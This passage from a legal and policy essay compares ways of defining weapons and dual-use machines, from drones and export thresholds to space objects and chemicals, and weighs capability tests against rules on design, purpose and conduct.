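Like the old rules, the directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault, but it expressly includes software and AI systems. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduces through a later update.

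Several provisions help claimants who cannot inspect the code. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant proves that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect is likely.

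The directive works well for a pedestrian hit by a falling delivery drone. The pedestrian does not have to show that the drone was a weapon, that its software was high-risk or that anyone was careless. The directive also has no general exception for military products, so a person hit by an army's driverless lorry might have a claim against its manufacturer.

The directive compensates for death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not for purely financial losses, so an airline could not use it to recover the cost of a closed runway. A building firm could not claim for damage to a crane that it used only for work. The organisations that the Claude models entered would also have struggled to claim in Europe, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes and a company can defend itself by showing that it had not put the product on the market. These claimants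 would have to rely on contracts or national law, under which they often need to prove fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

Compensation for obstruction is hard to win even when somebody dies. If a taxi delayed an ambulance and the patient died, the family would have to prove that the taxi was defective, although its designers and most pedestrians may want it to stop when uncertain. The family would also have to prove that the delay caused the death. The directive's presumptions could help with both points, but the manufacturer can rebut them, and its lawyers would probably point to other causes of delay that day.

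## Definitions based on measured capability

Under the AI Act, much of the evidence about a system's purpose comes from its maker. A capability definition relies instead on something an official can weigh, time or count. Drafters usually write such a definition in four steps.

1. They choose a property linked to the harm they want to prevent.
2. They set a threshold for it.
3. They specify how to measure it, since a drone's range, for instance, depends on the wind and the load.
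4. They add exceptions for machines that pass the threshold but that nobody wants to restrict.

### The missile regime's two numbers

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), formed in April 1987, is a voluntary arrangement under which members restrict exports of missiles and other unmanned systems that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its 35 members include most of the world's main missile makers, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*.

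The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime were thinking mainly of nuclear weapons. They took 500 kilograms as the weight of a fairly crude nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as a distance at which a missile matters strategically even in a small region. Any rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres is in Category I, whether it is a ballistic missile, a space rocket or a reconnaissance drone. Members have agreed to a strong presumption that they will refuse to export anything in this category.

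The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines a drone's range as the greatest distance it can fly one way, with full tanks, in still air and at its most economical speed and height. Officials ignore operational restrictions and the limits of the radio link, so a maker cannot bring a drone's range under 300 kilometres by selling it with a weak transmitter. Payload is everything the drone can carry that it does not need in order to fly, including munitions and removable cameras.

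A government reviewing an export also has to consider how far the buyer could trade range against payload. For an aircraft that burns fuel, a standard approximation is

R = K × ln(m₁ / m₂)

where R is the range, m₁ is the mass at take-off, m₂ is the mass once the fuel has gone, and K is a distance that depends on the engine and the aerodynamics. Suppose a cargo drone takes off at 2,000 kilograms, of which 650 can be either fuel or cargo, and K is 5,000 kilometres. With 300 kilograms of cargo and 350 of fuel, it flies about 960 kilometres. The maker could truthfully advertise it as a 300-kilogram carrier, well below the payload limit. But with 500 kilograms of cargo and 150 of fuel, the same aircraft flies about 390 kilometres, which puts it in Category I.

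Category II includes the remaining rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, whatever they carry. Members have more discretion over these exports, according to the regime's handbook, MTCR (2017). The category also covers a drone of any range if it can fly autonomously or out of its operator's sight and has a spraying system that holds more than 20 litres. The drafters were presumably worried about chemical and biological agents, but the Annex's examples of aerosols are pesticides and chemicals for cloud seeding. An ordinary farm drone can therefore need an export licence. Model aircraft are exempt if they are "specially designed" for recreation or competition, which is a test of design rather than measured capability.

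The Annex's glossary defines terms like the one that caused trouble in the negotiations on blinding lasers. "Specially designed" equipment has only one use, which is how the French delegation understood "specifically designed". "Designed or modified" equipment suits a particular application but may have others. Equipment is "capable of" a use if it is suitable for that use, even if nobody has configured it that way. If states read the Geneva phrase "capable of" in the same way, it could cover an armed robot that nobody has yet set up to choose targets.

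### Treating a Reaper like an F-16

The American MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, carries about 1,700 kilograms and flies well over 1,000 kilometres, far above both limits. In September 2025 the US State Department announced that it would treat such drones like fighter jets, such as the F-16, rather than missile systems (Gordon, 2025, *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*). Officials now review each sale case by case under the rules for conventional arms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. The National Law Review describes this as a departure from the strong presumption against such exports.

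In 2020, the first Trump administration had already begun treating selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 kilometres an hour, and the Biden administration kept that policy. Ford (2020), then a State Department official, defended the policy in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, arguing that these drones met the numerical definition without posing a threat of nuclear delivery. He called the regime "gravely out of date" in its treatment of them. The 2020 policy at least relied on another measurement, speed, whereas the 2025 policy relies on a resemblance to crewed aircraft.

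The threshold stayed at 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres, and nobody disputed how much a Reaper can carry. American officials were in effect arguing about its purpose. They saw it as an aircraft that watches, strikes and returns, whereas the regime's founders had worried about vehicles that deliver a warhead on a one-way trip.

This argument has some force. An F-16 can carry more than 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, but the regime has never covered it, because it has a pilot. The regime's capability test had always depended on first deciding which kinds of object to measure, just as the Geneva description covers only combinations that contain a weapon. However, the comparison with fighters gives exporters little guidance. Although the Washington Institute favoured the reinterpretation, it found no clear principles on which drones the United States would sell, or to whom.

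The early effects depended heavily on the buyer. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* cites a Reuters report that the change would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia. Meanwhile, the United States had declined to supply large drones to Ukraine for fear that its enemies would capture the technology.

Other American rules still use the old numbers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to export certain civilian cargo and spraying drones to close partners, but only if the drone cannot carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In August it applied the same limit to an exception for some military drones. The government seems to have kept the threshold where it was convenient and relaxed it where it would have hindered a large sale.

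### Endurance, wind and China's rules

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its limits for drones are based on how long they can fly and how well they cope with wind. The American version, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), applied in January 2026 to a drone designed for controlled flight out of its operator's natural sight if it also met one of two conditions:

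- an endurance of at least an hour
- an endurance of at least 30 minutes, and a design that allows take-off and stable flight in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour (25 knots) or more

Endurance means flying time at sea level, in a standard atmosphere and without wind, which is easy to measure. The conditions on sight and gusts depend on what the drone is "designed to" do, so the maker's specifications matter more for those. DJI's Mavic 3, for example, flies for up to 46 minutes, and the company rates it for winds of up to 12 metres a second, or about 43 kilometres an hour, just below the limit for gusts. A maker's rating can therefore affect whether a drone meets the definition, though there is no public evidence that DJI chose this one for that reason.

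*Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, found that most commercially available drones met the American criteria by 2026. CTA (2026), a technology trade association, told the government that companies now need long flights to inspect power lines, pipelines and railways. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed the wind condition and raised the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. It had concluded that many of the traditional measurements were no longer a meaningful way to make security distinctions, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026).

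The same August rule relies more on purpose. American officials raised the endurance limit and used checks on buyers to cover some of the drones it no longer covered. According to the law firm WSGR, a company selling one of the shorter-endurance drones to China or five other countries must check that the buyer does not plan a military use, even for some drones that were below the old 30-minute limit. If a maker adds a single feature for a military customer that civilian buyers would not get, "regardless of significance", it should check whether the drone now counts as a military item.

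China combines the two approaches more openly. It does not belong to Wassenaar, but in 2015 it began to require export licences for drones that met endurance and wind thresholds much like Wassenaar's. In September 2023 it extended its controls to more drones and to parts such as engines, infrared cameras and lasers that exceeded listed specifications. A year later it dropped a temporary control on some consumer drones and banned the export of any unlisted civilian drone if the exporter knows, or should know, that the buyer will use it for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

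Companies can use the Chinese list to work out when to apply for a licence, while the ban covers small drones that no sensible threshold would include, such as a quadcopter that a soldier will convert to drop grenades. But the list depends on honest paperwork, and the ban depends on what an exporter knows about a customer. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engines had reached a Russian maker of attack drones in shipments labelled as industrial refrigeration units. Customs officers cannot apply either test to a machine if they believe a false label.

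### Five conditions for cluster munitions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, uses measurements to decide what to leave out of a ban. A cluster munition scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, many of which may fail to explode and injure people later. The convention's basic definition is a design test, covering munitions "designed to disperse or release" explosive submunitions of under 20 kilograms each. But a munition is exempt if it meets all five of these conditions:

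- it contains fewer than ten submunitions
- each weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target
- each has an electronic device that destroys it if it fails to explode normally
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs out

The best evidence on these conditions comes from weapons that met only some of them. Israel fired M85 submunitions with a self-destruct mechanism into Lebanon in 2006. Tests had suggested that one or two per cent would fail, but in 2007 Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined strike sites and found failure rates of around ten per cent. Their report helped persuade negotiators that a self-destruct mechanism was not enough for an exemption.

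The American CBU-105 bomb came closer to meeting the conditions. Its warheads search for vehicles and can destroy or deactivate themselves, but it carries 40 of them, each weighing less than four kilograms. After the Saudi-led coalition used the bomb in Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch found unexploded warheads, some still attached to the canisters that should have released them. An exemption based on the advanced features alone would have covered this weapon.

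The limit on the number of submunitions reduces harm even if a manufacturer overstates their reliability. At a failure rate of ten per cent, an artillery shell with 49 submunitions leaves about five unexploded, while a shell with two submunitions leaves about one for every five shells fired.

There is less evidence about weapons that meet all five conditions. Ukraine has received two such artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, each with two submunitions. There seems to be no published field survey of how often they fail. The conditions have therefore kept some weapons that left dangerous remnants out of the exemption, but nobody has shown how safe the exempted weapons are in battle. The conditions about numbers and weight are also much easier to verify than a promised failure rate, because an inspector can open a shell and count the submunitions.

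### Objections to thresholds

Drafters can narrow an over-broad capability test with a threshold and exceptions, but they have to foresee which lawful users will need an exception. A US rule from August 2025 extended arms export controls to large unmanned underwater vehicles that companies use for ocean research, oil and gas work and seabed construction, according to K&L Gates' *ITAR Final Rule Revises the USML and Adds New License Exemption* (2025). The same rule, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), added a licence exemption for certain activities with these vehicles.

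As with the rules on obstruction, an over-broad definition does less harm when it only requires people to ask permission, and the missile regime and the Wassenaar limits mostly require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its January 2026 changes would reduce licence applications by only 30 a year. That suggests a modest burden, although the estimate leaves out companies that the rules deterred from trying to export. A ban using the same thresholds would have stopped the farm and pipeline drones altogether.

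Manufacturers also design products to fall just under a limit. Russia's export version of the Iskander missile carries 480 kilograms for 280 kilometres. India and Russia's jointly developed BrahMos cruise missile had an official range of 290 kilometres until India joined the missile regime in 2016. Within a year India had tested a version with a range of about 450 kilometres. Designing to just under a limit is not always evasion, since a shorter-range missile is a less capable weapon and a drone kept just under 250 grams does less harm when it falls. It becomes a serious problem when the buyer can easily restore the missing capability. The missile regime's rules on full tanks and on trading payload for range are partly meant to prevent this.

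Thresholds also become outdated, covering either too much or too little. Civilian drones came to exceed the 30-minute limit, while the small drones that cause so many of the deaths in Ukraine carry a tiny fraction of 500 kilograms. A national agency can respond fairly quickly, as the American one did within seven months in 2026. International lists change more slowly because both the missile regime and Wassenaar need consensus, and Russia belongs to both. The European Commission (2025) reported that the export control regimes agreed few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour after its invasion of Ukraine had made decisions difficult. SIPRI found only incremental updates in 2025. The Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold more easily because it doesn't need unanimous agreement among governments.

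Software updates are harder to deal with because they can give a drone new abilities after an inspection. The missile regime covers part of this problem. It controls software for converting certain crewed aircraft into drones, and it lets a company that has lawfully exported a machine send bug fixes only if they do not otherwise enhance what the machine can do. A similar rule for autonomous systems could require a new assessment whenever an update adds a listed ability, such as following a person. But someone outside the company would have to find out about the update, which leaves no visible trace.

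### Whether an inspector can tell

The fullest study of this difficulty is Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They asked why states manage to limit some dual-use technologies but not others, and proposed two variables.

Two variables affect how states can verify an agreement. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the machine looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. States need closer inspections to detect cheating when the uses are hard to distinguish. If the technology is also widely used, those inspections reveal military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement.

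Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies, some of which they divided by period, making 29 episodes.

| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or limited inspections | Drones since 2006, motor vehicles, cyber weapons: no agreements |

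They call the bottom right cell, for technologies with many uses that are hard to tell apart, a "dead zone". Space technology has been in it since about 1970. When the United States sought a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted it to include the Space Shuttle, because a craft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans regarded the shuttle as civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that. By 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that inspections would reveal too much, and three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 all failed. A capability test would have settled whether the shuttle could attack a satellite, though neither government would have liked the result.

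Vaynman and Volpe code 23 of the 29 episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone, though, and motor vehicles are a weak example because states probably had little to gain from limiting them. Vaynman and Volpe exclude some other technologies from the study for that reason. Their entry of "no agreements" for drones since 2006 presumably means no new ones, since the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement restricted drone exports throughout that period.

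This exception shows that capability tests can be practical when a state doesn't have to let a rival's inspectors into its factories. Under an export rule, a government examines machines made by its own companies, and a domestic safety agency can demand a test flight. The study's pessimistic conclusions apply mainly to treaties under which states would verify one another's drones. A weapons convention widened to include delivery drones would be such a treaty if it included any verification.

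### A draft definition and three machines

Suppose a national regulator adopts the following draft. A machine needs a licence if it can move without a person steering it, or out of its operator's sight, and can also do one of two things:

- hit something with more than 1,000 joules of kinetic energy
- carry a load of more than 200 grams through the air

Testers measure both at full load and in still air, and they ignore any software limit that an owner could remove. The draft exempts road vehicles that already have safety approval, because it would otherwise cover every driverless car.

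| Machine | Impact limit | Load limit | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drone, 36 kg at 20 m/s | Above, at about 7,200 J | Above | Yes |
| Driverless taxi stopped in front of a fire engine | Exempt | Does not fly | No |
| 1 kg quadcopter converted to drop a 250 g grenade, at 15 m/s | Below, at about 140 J | Above | Yes |

Unlike any definition of a weapon, the draft covers the delivery drone before it has hit anyone. It also covers drones that take blood to hospitals or carry ropes to stranded climbers. Requiring a licence for these may be acceptable if it is quick and cheap to get, but aviation authorities already approve operations of this kind, so a second licence would need to add something that their approval doesn't provide.

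A definition based on payload covers a quadcopter carrying a grenade because of the load it can lift, which was the same before anyone attached the grenade. Many photographers use drones that can lift as much, so they would need licences too. The regulator could exempt them by covering only drones with a release hook, but a soldier can print a hook in an hour, and the rule would then apply no earlier than the American ban on armed drones does. Raising the payload limit to two kilograms would also exempt the photographers, but the rule would no longer cover the quadcopter carrying the grenade.

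If the regulator deletes the exemption for road vehicles, the draft easily covers the taxi, since a two-tonne car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 193,000 joules of kinetic energy. But its owner would then need a licence because of what the car might hit, and that requirement does nothing about obstruction.

To cover the obstruction, the regulator has to add a place and a time to the definition. It could, for instance, include any driverless vehicle that stands for more than two minutes in an area an emergency official has marked. The taxi would then be covered at 5.35 in the afternoon but not at 5.30, although the car itself had not changed. An inspector could not apply that part of the definition at the factory, because it describes what the car does in a particular street.

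## Rules on conduct instead of objects

A definition of "weapon" that covers a taxi only while it is doing certain things is a rule about conduct. Lawmakers can also regulate what people do, or what they keep a thing for, without first deciding whether the thing is a weapon. Traffic law, aviation law and the rules on attacks in international humanitarian law (IHL) already work this way.

The closest precedent in arms control is space, where almost nobody can tell which objects are weapons. Two satellites in crossing orbits can meet at ten kilometres a second, and at that speed a 500-kilogram satellite has as much kinetic energy relative to the other as about six tonnes of TNT. In February 2009 a dead Russian satellite and a working American one, neither of them a weapon, collided by accident over Siberia and left about 2,000 pieces large enough to track. Any satellite that can change its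 orbit could in principle ram another on purpose, though hitting something at that speed takes very good tracking and steering. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, points out that even a tiny rock can destroy an important satellite.

### The Russian–Chinese draft treaty

In 2008, Russia and China proposed a ban on weapons in space, which they revised in 2014. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* (2014) defines a weapon in outer space as any object there, or part of one, "produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt the normal functioning of objects" in space, in the air or on the ground, or to kill people. States would promise not to place any such weapon in space.

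This is a design test, in which "converted" has the same role as "adapted" in the definition of a booby-trap. The Stimson Center's *Russia and China Propose Treaty Banning Space Weapons* criticised the 2008 version as too narrow because it said "specially produced or converted". The revised draft omits "specially", much as the Ottawa negotiators dropped "primarily".

The United States objected mainly to what the ban did not cover. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Analysis of a Draft Treaty on Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* (2008), it noted that a country could still develop, build and store orbital weapons on the ground, ready to launch. A country could also deploy missiles that hit satellites from below, since these never enter orbit. China had destroyed one of its own weather satellites with such a missile in January 2007, and the United States concluded that the draft might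 have permitted that test, because a state's attack on its own satellite is not hostile. The draft also left verification to a later protocol.

The 2014 text addressed some of the smaller complaints, for instance by requiring consensus for amendments instead of a simple majority. But it still allowed the missiles and postponed verification, and the American ambassador called it "fundamentally flawed", according to SpaceNews.

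The objections are good, but a better definition probably would not have satisfied the country making them. The 2008 paper also says that for thirty years the United States had opposed any arms control that limited its research, testing or operations in space.

### The debris-removal craft

A craft that removes dead satellites has to approach an uncooperative object, match its speed and tumbling, grab it, and drag it to another orbit. The same steps would disable a working satellite. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, gives the example of a robotic arm that could remove debris or attack an adversary's spacecraft. In January 2022 the Chinese craft Shijian-21 towed a dead Chinese navigation satellite out of a crowded orbit. This was useful, and it also proved that China could move a large satellite that could not maneuver away.

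Under the draft treaty the craft is probably not a weapon, even though it could attack a satellite, because its makers built it to clear debris and a dead satellite has no normal functioning to disrupt. But the wording is ambiguous. If "destroy" applies to the objects themselves and not to their functioning, a craft that drags old rocket stages down to burn up in the atmosphere was "produced" to destroy objects in outer space, and the treaty bans it even if it only clears debris. Adding "converted" does little to solve the problem, because an operator who wants to attack a rival's satellite may only have to direct the craft to it, without modifying the craft.

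The draft's other main promise handles the craft much better. States would not use force against one another's space objects, and force means any action "intended to inflict damage" on them, by any means. A separate clause exempts action to stop an out-of-control object if the responsible state has asked for it. The craft could therefore take hold of a Russian rocket stage at Russia's request, but could not wreck a working Japanese satellite. Liu, in slides for the Chinese foreign ministry, describes the treaty as aimed at "banning the behaviors rather than the weapon itself". That description fits the promise on force but not the ban on placing weapons, which cannot work without a definition of a weapon.

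A rule about intended damage does not cover a craft that parks ten metres from someone else's satellite and waits. Raju notes that states have no explicit duty to announce such approaches or to keep their distance. The Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (July 2026) suggested that states refrain from close approaches without consent and, where possible, announce manoeuvres in advance.

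Consent is easier to establish than intent. Tracking stations can measure how close a craft came, and the satellite's owner knows whether it agreed. The rule would have allowed the joint operation in September 2025 in which an American satellite inspected a British one. It would also have allowed the Chinese manoeuvres that American officials described as "dogfighting" in March 2025, since all five craft were China's own. The obvious difficulty is that the major military powers would have to stop inspecting one another's satellites without asking. A requirement to give advance notice would also need an exception for autonomous satellites. SpaceX's Starlink satellites dodge other objects automatically, hundreds of thousands of times a year, and often nobody could announce the manoeuvre first.

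### The resolution on missile tests

The United Nations has made the most progress where it addressed a single act. The UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) calls on all states to commit not to carry out such tests. A direct-ascent missile travels from the Earth to the satellite without first entering orbit. The resolution is not binding, but it is about as clear as a conduct rule can be, since several countries have radars that can detect the pieces when a missile breaks up a satellite.

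The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution against destructive anti-satellite missile tests on 7 December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions, according to its voting record. Via Satellite (2022) lists Russia, China, Iran and Syria among those against. India abstained, as SpaceNews reported. By October 2023, 37 states had committed not to conduct such tests, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests*. Only four countries have shown that they can destroy a satellite with a direct-ascent missile, and of these only the United States had promised to stop.

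The resolution omits a good deal:

- missiles that a state builds and stores but does not test
- tests in which the missile deliberately misses
- attacks in wartime, which are not tests
- lasers, jammers and weapons already in orbit

According to its preamble, other kinds of anti-satellite systems might also do similar harm. China complained that the text did not restrict developing or possessing the missiles. The United States had made much the same criticism of China's own draft.

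A rule on conduct can still depend on purpose if it bans only "tests". In February 2008 the American navy shot down a failing American spy satellite with an interceptor built for missile defence. The government said it was protecting people from the toxic fuel on board, and critics suspected a demonstration. A rule on conduct can cover the interceptor whatever it was designed for, but under a ban on testing the government could say that this was not a test. A ban on destroying satellites by missile would have been harder to evade, though somebody would have to judge whether its exception for real emergencies applied.

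### The UN talks in 2026

A UN working group on preventing an arms race in space has a mandate until 2028. It replaced two rival groups, one to work on responsible behaviour and the other on a binding treaty (UNODA, *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race*). Its first session was meant to get past the division between behaviour and weapons capabilities but became stuck on procedure, according to Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* (2025).

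Little has come of it since. In March 2026, *A Results Oriented and Form Flexible Approach to PAROS* (2026), by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, found that the discussion of solutions had stayed conceptual and that governments had written few of them, if any, into national regulations. Canada and Pakistan presented working papers in July, according to VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026). A second year of talks had ended by early December and yielded "arguably very little", according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026).

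*A New Arms Race is Threatening to Take-off* (Deen, 2026) reports that the American air force secretary said in September that the United States had deployed weapons in space. In October China fired an interceptor from an orbiting satellite, apparently at a missile launched from Earth. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) reports that the American commander in the Pacific was surprised by the test's "brazenness".

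China's own draft treaty would have banned that interceptor, since it was plainly built to destroy things. The 2022 resolution did not cover it, because it started from orbit and its target was not a satellite. The treaty's older definition therefore works better than the conduct rule for purpose-built weapons, but it fails for debris-removal craft.

### Chlorine and the general purpose criterion

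The chemical and biological weapons treaties instead define weapons largely by purpose, though a manufacturer's description of its product is not decisive. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar rule for germs and toxins.

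Chlorine illustrates how a rule on conduct works. The German army released it at Ypres in 1915, and waterworks use it every day. It is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of especially dangerous chemicals, but the convention covers it by default because it is toxic. If each person uses 200 litres of water a day and every litre needs two milligrams of chlorine, waterworks need 400 milligrams of chlorine per person per day.

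| Holder | Stock | Daily need | The stock would last | Chemical weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterworks for 100,000 people | 2 tonnes | 40 kg | 50 days | No |
| Army base of 1,000, also "for water" | 50 tonnes | 0.4 kg | About 340 years | Yes, unless another permitted purpose explains it |
| Unit that plans to gas a village | Two cylinders | None | Not applicable | Yes |

The base commander's statement of purpose does not help, because the quantity is inconsistent with it. The third row needs no threshold. The convention covers the chlorine even if the cylinders are ordinary industrial ones, which would probably fall outside its separate rule on devices "specifically designed" to harm people with toxic chemicals. Protocol III has the opposite result for white phosphorus, because it defines the munition, not the chemical.

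A purpose-based definition can be broad. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers every toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, whereas the EU's AI Act and the treaties on lasers and incendiary weapons cover an object only once someone shows that it has a harmful or sensitive purpose. The convention's criterion also covers chemicals invented after 1993 and, unlike the resolution on missile tests, applies to stockpiles.

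Rules on conduct have a mixed record. By July 2023, international inspectors had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than 70,000 tonnes. Most of that was mustard gas and nerve agents, which hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to hold in such quantities. In April 2018, however, two chlorine cylinders fell on apartment buildings in Douma, Syria, and killed 43 people. The convention's organisation, the OPCW, concluded in January 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped them, which the Syrian government of the time denied. Inspectors could not have picked out those two cylinders beforehand, because chlorine has many ordinary uses. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

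### Would it transfer to drones?

A drone treaty on this model might cover every autonomous machine able to injure someone, except those held for permitted purposes, in types and numbers consistent with those purposes. It would cover a quadcopter whose owner intended to attach a grenade, even before the grenade was attached. A photographer would need no licence, which is an advantage over the payload limit.

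It is hard to decide which purposes to prohibit. The chemical treaty can leave chemical warfare off its list of permitted purposes because nearly every government has given it up, but no government with a serious army has given up armed drones. If fighting lawfully with drones is a permitted purpose, an army can hold as many as it likes and the criterion excludes almost nothing. States could prohibit something narrower, such as attacks on people without human control, but they would then face the same argument they have had in Geneva about what human control means.

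Quantities are also weaker evidence of intended use for autonomous systems than for chemicals. A small base has no plausible peaceful use for fifty tonnes of chlorine, but a thousand quadcopters could be meant for an attack or a light show. Counting copies of a targeting program doesn't help an inspector at all, because one copy can be duplicated without limit.

Inspection would also be difficult. The OPCW can inspect about 5,000 industrial plants, and before the pandemic it visited some 240 of them a year. Ukraine alone makes millions of drones, many in small workshops that move to avoid attack. Inspectors would need to read customers' orders and flight software to learn what the machines were for, which would put such a treaty in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone".

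A national government could use the criterion more modestly, to prosecute someone who keeps drones and explosives without an innocent explanation. Many countries already have similar offences for explosives and burglary tools. Such an offence would not help with the falling delivery drone, because the person who holds it has a proper purpose.

### Aircraft used to kill

On 11 September 2001, hijackers used unmodified airliners as weapons. The Beijing Convention of 2010, in force since 2018, addresses such attacks without redefining airliners. It criminalises using a civil aircraft in service "for the purpose of causing death, serious bodily injury, or serious damage" to property or the environment. A separate offence covers releasing explosives from such an aircraft in a way likely to kill.

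The offences in the convention do not require a pilot on board. If someone sends a civil delivery drone across a border and into a crowd, the convention seems to apply, and its offence on explosives also seems to apply if the drone drops a grenade. The convention excludes military, customs and police aircraft, and what armed forces do in an armed conflict. It also requires an international element, so an attack by a drone that never leaves its own country is normally a matter for that country's criminal law.

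The rule can still apply when a system is autonomous. A person who programs a drone to find a crowd and dive into it has the required purpose, even if the software chooses the route and the moment. The convention does not cover the crashes of two Amazon drones that hit a crane in Arizona, because it punishes only what a person does "unlawfully and intentionally", and nobody intended the crashes. A firm that kept flying drones it knew to be faulty would be reckless, but it would still lack the purpose of causing death.

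Removing the intent requirement would be the wrong fix. The penalties are severe because the crime is deliberate, and few people would want an engineer tried as a hijacker over a software fault. Space law handles accidents better. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object does on the ground, even without proof of fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars without having to argue that the satellite was a weapon, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million.

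### Timing, attribution and stockpiles

How late a conduct rule acts depends on which act it forbids.

| Act | What someone has to establish | When the rule acts |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching a satellite without consent | Distance, and the owner's refusal | Before any contact |
| Holding chlorine for an attack | Purpose, or a quantity that makes no sense | Before the attack, if anyone looks |
| Testing a missile on a satellite | That the satellite broke up, and who fired | After the debris is in orbit |
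| Using a civil aircraft to kill | A person's purpose | During or after the attack, unless police find the plan |

Regulating the earlier acts gives officials more chance to prevent harm, but harmless people also perform those acts. For example, most craft that come near a satellite will do no damage. Lawmakers therefore face the over-inclusion problem again, though it is milder when a rule only requires people to ask permission.

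Every rule in the table depends on someone being able to identify who broke it. This is easier in space, because few countries launch satellites and many watch them. It is much harder with small drones. Police never found a pilot at Gatwick, so the rule against flying there could not be enforced. Even after Douma, where the cylinders were lying in the buildings, investigators took nearly five years to name the air force responsible. A ban on possession also requires attribution, but when an illegal object is found in a warehouse, its owner is usually nearby.

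Defenders of conduct rules can reply that some rules weaken stockpiles indirectly. Militaries will have less trust in a missile they have never seen hit a satellite, so a ban on tests makes new weapons less attractive. The effect is uneven because countries that have already tested keep what they learned, which may be part of why India abstained in 2022.

Rules on conduct restrain ramming drones even less, since an army can practise on its own targets without outsiders noticing. It could stockpile a hundred thousand of them and break no such rule until it launched them at a city. If states think nobody should own such a stockpile, they have to ban the drones themselves. A definition of a weapon is good enough for that ban because the drones are built to attack people.
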